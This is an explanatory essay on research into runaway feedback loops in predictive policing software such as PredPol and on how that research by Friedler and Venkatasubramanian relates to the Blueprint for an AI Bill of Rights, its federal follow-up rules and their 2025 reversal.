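The remedy is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often police were sent to find them. Suppose officers spend 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, with the same rates of 10% and 11%. They discover 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The correction discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 9 and 9.9 on average, the same 10 to 11 ratio as the true crime rates. It keeps all reported crimes, since patrols didn't produce them.

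A police department could do this without access to the software's code, because the correction changes only the input data. With the correction, both the urn model and PredPol fluctuated around the correct shares in the simulations, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

The correction works only if the records that remain are accurate. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but half as much is recorded in B because residents there call the police less or officers overlook more. The corrected system would send two thirds of the patrols to A. The correction removes the feedback but keeps the WYSIWYG assumption about crime records. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if reported and discovered crime don't reflect the true rates, and cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

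Chapman, Grylls and colleagues used synthetic crime data in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* and found that the choice of model alone can create a biased feedback loop, even without biased records.

The problem extends beyond policing. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, and a parole board learns who reoffends only among the prisoners it releases. In 2022 Reader and others, including Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, followed up by modeling feedback in societal systems more generally.

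### PredPol's reply

PredPol said that its software used no data on race and that this "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems (The Markup, 2021). That is a weak defense, because the software uses location, which can be a proxy for race.

Two of the company's founders gave a better reply in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). There, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler point out that such systems learn mostly from crimes the public reports, such as burglary, and not from drug arrests. If a loop arises, they say, it leads police toward places where residents call for help. The urn model partly supports them, since the feedback disappears when discovered crimes have no weight. But the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research organization, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that communities also differ in how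 much crime they report, so these reports are likely to be biased too.

Brantingham and colleagues also had data from a field experiment. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others. The days were assigned at random, and the officers didn't know which method had been used. The racial mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two methods. Arrests inside the boxes were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same for both methods in two divisions. In the third, they were lower on the algorithm's days, at 8.5% against 14.9% on the analyst's.

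This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm skewed arrests no more than the analysts did. It can't show that either was unbiased, because the trial had no neutral comparison. The trial also couldn't detect a feedback loop, because the two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions and the records from one could influence the maps for the other.

In The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), journalists analyzed the actual predictions of PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica that year. The law professor Andrew Ferguson called the analysis the first of its kind. In 38 jurisdictions, the software disproportionately directed officers to neighborhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents than the surrounding city or county, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). More crime, more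 reporting of crime or feedback from the software's own predictions could each produce that pattern. The journalists couldn't establish whether officers had followed the predictions, or whether any particular stop or arrest resulted from them.

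## How far did this research shape the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights?

Two of the three researchers joined the Biden White House in 2021 and worked on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Venkatasubramanian was Assistant Director for Science and Justice from May 2021 to 15 August 2022, and Friedler was Assistant Director for Data and Democracy from July 2021 to December 2022. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and can't make laws or regulations, published the 73-page white paper on 4 October 2022, seven weeks after Venkatasubramanian left.

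The Blueprint has five principles:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have protection from abusive data practices and a say in how others use data about them.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
- People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human who can fix problems.

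A technical companion turns each principle into detailed expectations for any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, whether or not anyone calls it AI. Venkatasubramanian defended this scope to Justin Hendrix in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). He said that people call the same method AI or not as it suits them, so the government should ask who is being hurt. The 2014 paper on disparate impact had also started from outcomes.

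### Writing for lawyers and officials

The researchers had been addressing people outside computer science for years. In April 2016, all three presented "Hiring by Algorithm" at Yale Law School with the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa. Friedler describes the talk in her curriculum vitae as a translation of the 2014 paper for a legal audience. She also spoke that year on "Biased Data, Biased Algorithms" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator.

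That July, Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and 11 others wrote *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. They wrote it for developers and product managers. In it, accountability includes a duty to explain or justify decisions and to reduce harm. One of its five principles, responsibility, is that every system needs a person "with the authority to deal with its adverse individual or societal effects", as quoted in the blog post *Making algorithms accountable*. The Blueprint's fifth principle similarly promises "a person who can quickly consider and remedy problems".

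Friedler and Venkatasubramanian also advised courts. Venkatasubramanian sat on a research council for New York City's tool for predicting which defendants will fail to appear in court, according to the program for *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: One Year Later* (2023), a William & Mary event where both spoke. Friedler advised Philadelphia's courts from 2019 until she joined OSTP.

Of their papers, the one that most obviously resembles the Blueprint is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), which Friedler and Venkatasubramanian wrote without Scheidegger, with colleagues including Selbst and boyd. They criticize abstraction, the basic computer science habit of treating a program as a self-contained part with inputs and outputs. They argue that researchers who do this can produce fairness methods that fail, or even cause harm, once people use them, and they name five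 "traps" that result.

Suppose a county court buys software that predicts who will miss a hearing, and its designers have made the error rates equal across racial groups. The table shows how the designers could still fall into each trap, as defined in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), and which of the Blueprint's recommendations would help.

| Trap | What could go wrong at the court | Related expectation in the Blueprint |
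|---|---|---|
| Framing: leaving out part of the system | Judges overrule the scores more often for one group | Test the role of human operators as well as the software |
| Portability: moving a tool to a new setting | The tool comes from a city with better public transport | Test again when conditions differ |
| Formalism: reducing fairness to mathematics | Defendants have no way to contest a score | Let people appeal to a human |
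| Ripple effect: overlooking how a tool changes its surroundings | Judges stop asking about defendants' circumstances | Keep monitoring the system after launch |
| Solutionism: assuming that technology is the answer | Text message reminders would work better | Consider not using the system at all |

The paper and the Blueprint match closely on all five points, and two of the paper's five authors worked on the Blueprint. But testing, monitoring and appeals are also ordinary tools of regulation. OSTP notes in the Blueprint that its expectations often mirror existing practice, and compares them to safety rules for cars.

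### How the wording compares with the joint papers

Under the Blueprint, designers should test whether attributes in their data correlate with demographic information, and remove any proxies they find. This check is weaker than the 2014 test, which uses all the attributes together and so can also detect combinations that act as a proxy when no single attribute does.

The Blueprint leaves room for the 2014 repair, which uses each person's group membership. The Blueprint warns against using demographic information directly, but makes an exception for systems that use it to counter discrimination. Its expectations on discrimination don't mention the repair.

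OSTP asks for "a broad set of measures" to assess disparities, including comparisons of subgroups and calibration, and sets no threshold such as 80%. This is closer to the group's later findings than to its first paper, since their 2018 comparison of methods showed how unstable a single result can be. However, OSTP doesn't ask testers to repeat their measurements on different splits of the data, which was the main practical lesson of that comparison. It also doesn't advise what to do when a system can't satisfy two measures at once, such as calibration and equal error rates.

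Under the Blueprint, an organization that finds a disparity should document it and justify any continued use of the system. It should also compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact. These steps resemble disparate impact law, under which an employer can defend a practice as necessary but may still lose if a less discriminatory alternative exists. The drafters could have taken them from the law rather than from the papers.

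The Blueprint overlaps most specifically with this research on feedback loops. One of its examples of harm is a policing algorithm that repeatedly sent officers to neighborhoods they already visited, even where crime was not highest. The endnote cites Lum and Isaac's Oakland study and The Markup's investigation of PredPol, but not Ensign and colleagues' proof. OSTP also overstates the evidence, since the Oakland study was a simulation and the journalists couldn't show that feedback was the cause.

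For such loops, OSTP advises tracking data that comes from the output of earlier models, for instance with "a specialized type in a data schema", meaning a label built into the database. That detail suggests that a computer scientist contributed to the passage, but it doesn't indicate which one. Ensign and colleagues' correction depends on similar labels to separate the crimes that patrols discovered from those that residents reported. The Blueprint asks for careful validation of model-derived data but doesn't describe this correction.

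The Blueprint also calls for public consultation at every stage of a system's development, especially before launch, and for direct contact with the communities the system could harm. The three researchers had gone further in 2021. They wanted experts and the people affected to choose a system's assumptions. Under the Blueprint, those people raise concerns and the developer reconsiders the system, but still makes the decision.

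### Does the Blueprint ask for value assumptions?

The 2021 framework's main requirement was that designers state whether they trust their measurements (WYSIWYG) or assume that groups are essentially equal (WAE). The Blueprint's expectations on safety and discrimination don't include this requirement or use either term.

The Blueprint addresses the gap between a quality and its measurement. It says designers should check whether the outcome they predict validly measures what they care about, and OSTP warns that "unobservable targets may result in the inappropriate use of proxies". Here "proxies" means stand-ins for the quality of interest, not for race or sex. The Blueprint gives the example of a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate their future needs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients,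 and the algorithm underestimated their needs. In the framework's terms, need belongs to the construct space and cost to the observed space. OSTP credits the example to Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, and Obermeyer spoke at one of its panels.

An organization must also justify every disparity it leaves in place, so it can't simply assume WYSIWYG. OSTP thus leans toward WAE as a starting point but never states that assumption, although the three researchers had criticized other people's methods for leaving such assumptions unstated.

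### Other sources of the ideas

Venkatasubramanian gives most of the credit to others. When Hendrix asked how the Blueprint was developed, he described a whole team, public consultation and long discussions with federal agencies, which tried out draft guidance. He traced the plan to an October 2021 op-ed by Alondra Nelson, the sociologist who was OSTP's deputy director for science and society. But he and Friedler had joined OSTP before the op-ed appeared, so the plan may not have been Nelson's alone.

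According to the Blueprint, OSTP's consultation included six public panels, 130 responses to a request for information on biometric technology and two listening sessions attended by more than 300 people. OSTP heard from civil rights groups such as the ACLU and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and from companies including Google, Microsoft and Palantir. Speakers on several panels asked for early community input, and some on the welfare panel also warned of feedback loops, so both ideas had sources other than the papers.

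But some of those sources had ties to the two researchers. Venkatasubramanian opened the panels on criminal justice and welfare, and Friedler opened the one on AI and democratic values. Kristian Lum, whose Oakland study supplied the policing example, spoke on the criminal justice panel and later wrote a paper with both researchers. Surya Mattu, a journalist on The Markup's investigation, spoke on another panel. He had shared a $35,000 grant with them in 2016 for a project called "Could your data discriminate?" Christo Wilson, another panelist, had helped write the 2016 principles.

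Friedler and Venkatasubramanian both describe working on the Blueprint, but neither identifies particular passages as their own. The William & Mary program credits Venkatasubramanian with co-authoring it and Friedler with contributing to its development. Friedler also wrote the White House's launch post, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), with Nelson and Ami Fields-Meyer. In it, they suggest that policymakers turn the principles into law and that workers use them to argue for better conditions.

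None of the Blueprint's 115 endnotes cites Friedler, Venkatasubramanian or Scheidegger. This is weak evidence against their influence, since staff may have had good reasons not to cite themselves, but it leaves the Blueprint's wording as the only evidence for it. The wording is much closer to their broader thinking about how people use software than to their joint mathematical results. It is reasonable to infer that Friedler and Venkatasubramanian brought that thinking with them to OSTP, but there is much less reason to think that OSTP would have ignored proxies or feedback loops without them.

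### A bill of rights without legal force

The Blueprint's second page states that it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". Critics saw this as its main weakness. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's Blueprint* objected that the Blueprint relied on companies to regulate themselves, although many profit from AI's opacity. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) doubted that voluntary guardrails could work when some companies rush to deploy AI.

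Venkatasubramanian accepted the description but disagreed with the conclusion. He told Hendrix that OSTP had no power to make rules, and that if it had aimed for a comprehensive law, "this might never have happened". He hoped that state legislatures and federal agencies would adopt the principles piece by piece. Alex Engler, a Brookings researcher who also took part in the conversation, broadly supported that approach but thought it was probably a mistake to call an advisory document a bill of rights. Venkatasubramanian replied that the team may have discussed the title once or twice.

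Critics also objected to the Blueprint's exceptions for police and security agencies. The Blueprint lists predictive policing among the systems it covers, but states that its principles don't limit any lawful activity of law enforcement, national security or intelligence agencies. Police may keep consultations confidential and may not have to tell people that a system is in use. The blog post *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* quotes ReNika Moore of the ACLU as saying there should be "no loopholes or carve-outs". Engler called law enforcement "an enormous and somewhat disconcerting gap". Venkatasubramanian conceded that investigative tools had "very little governance" and described the area as a work in progress. The Blueprint is thus weakest on policing, the field in which the group had proved its result about runaway feedback loops.

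The Conversation's *The White House's AI Bill of Rights outlines five principles* criticized OSTP for not confronting racism and sexism as systems of oppression. This criticism is only partly fair. The Blueprint refers to "existing systemic biases in American society" and describes several harms to Black patients and students, but it treats them mainly as problems to test for and reduce.

### From white paper to federal rules

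The Blueprint defines algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of race, sex or another protected attribute, so it covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. In February 2023, President Biden used this definition almost word for word in an order on racial equity, according to a Fast Company article quoted by the Computing Community Consortium, on whose council Venkatasubramanian had served.

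The two researchers kept pressing for further action. In March 2023 they published a Brookings article with Engler, *How California and other states are tackling AI legislation*. That July, in Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities*, Friedler and her co-authors asked the administration to implement the Blueprint across the federal government. Her curriculum vitae also lists private advice to the offices of six US senators, including Chuck Schumer, and to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state legislator who works on AI bills.

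Biden's main AI order followed in October 2023. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies work, issued memo M-24-10 under it. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) describes the order and OMB's guidance as building on the Blueprint. The memo required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights, look for algorithmic discrimination and consult affected groups. Agencies had to stop using systems that didn't comply unless they got an extension or waiver. Less than 18 months after the Blueprint came out, many of its expectations were binding on the federal government, though not on private companies.

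### Reversal in 2025

These gains rested on presidential authority, so a new president could undo them. Donald Trump revoked both the AI order and the racial equity order on 20 January 2025. In April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with memo M-25-21. The new memo still required several of the Blueprint's general safeguards for "high-impact" AI: testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal. But it dropped the specific duties on algorithmic discrimination, the part of the Blueprint closest to the group's research.

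That research drew on the legal doctrine of disparate impact. On 23 April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid using the doctrine as far as the law allows and to give its enforcement low priority. The order can't abolish it in employment, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Workers can still sue under the statute, but they can expect less help from the government.

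States have been freer to continue. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, which it defined much as the Blueprint does, but legislators postponed the law before it could take effect. An Illinois law that came into force on 1 January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order doesn't itself repeal any of them.

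### What the two have done since

Friedler has continued to work on federal rules. She and Andrew Selbst, first author of the five traps paper, wrote *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. She also spoke at Berkeley's law school that year on "Research and Policy Leading to the OMB AI Guidance". The ACM policy committee she now chairs had responded to OSTP's request for information on biometrics. Her curriculum vitae lists a $200,000 Ford Foundation grant, shared with Danaé Metaxa, to provide technical support for civil rights audits of AI in 2025 and 2026, a return to the subject of the early papers.

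Venkatasubramanian focused on his center at Brown. According to the Computing Community Consortium, he wants it to go "beyond critique" by having students design technology for at-risk communities from the start instead of repairing damage later. He told The Brown Daily Herald, in *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science*, that computer scientists had used their ability to imagine new designs for a "narrow set of concerns", such as speed and efficiency.

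Both have focused on harm that automated systems already cause. None of the ten policy publications on Friedler's CV has a title about catastrophic risk from AI. The title of one, a 2023 policy brief, calls red-teaming "not a one-stop solution to AI harms". In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and AI companies also use the method to look for severe dangers.
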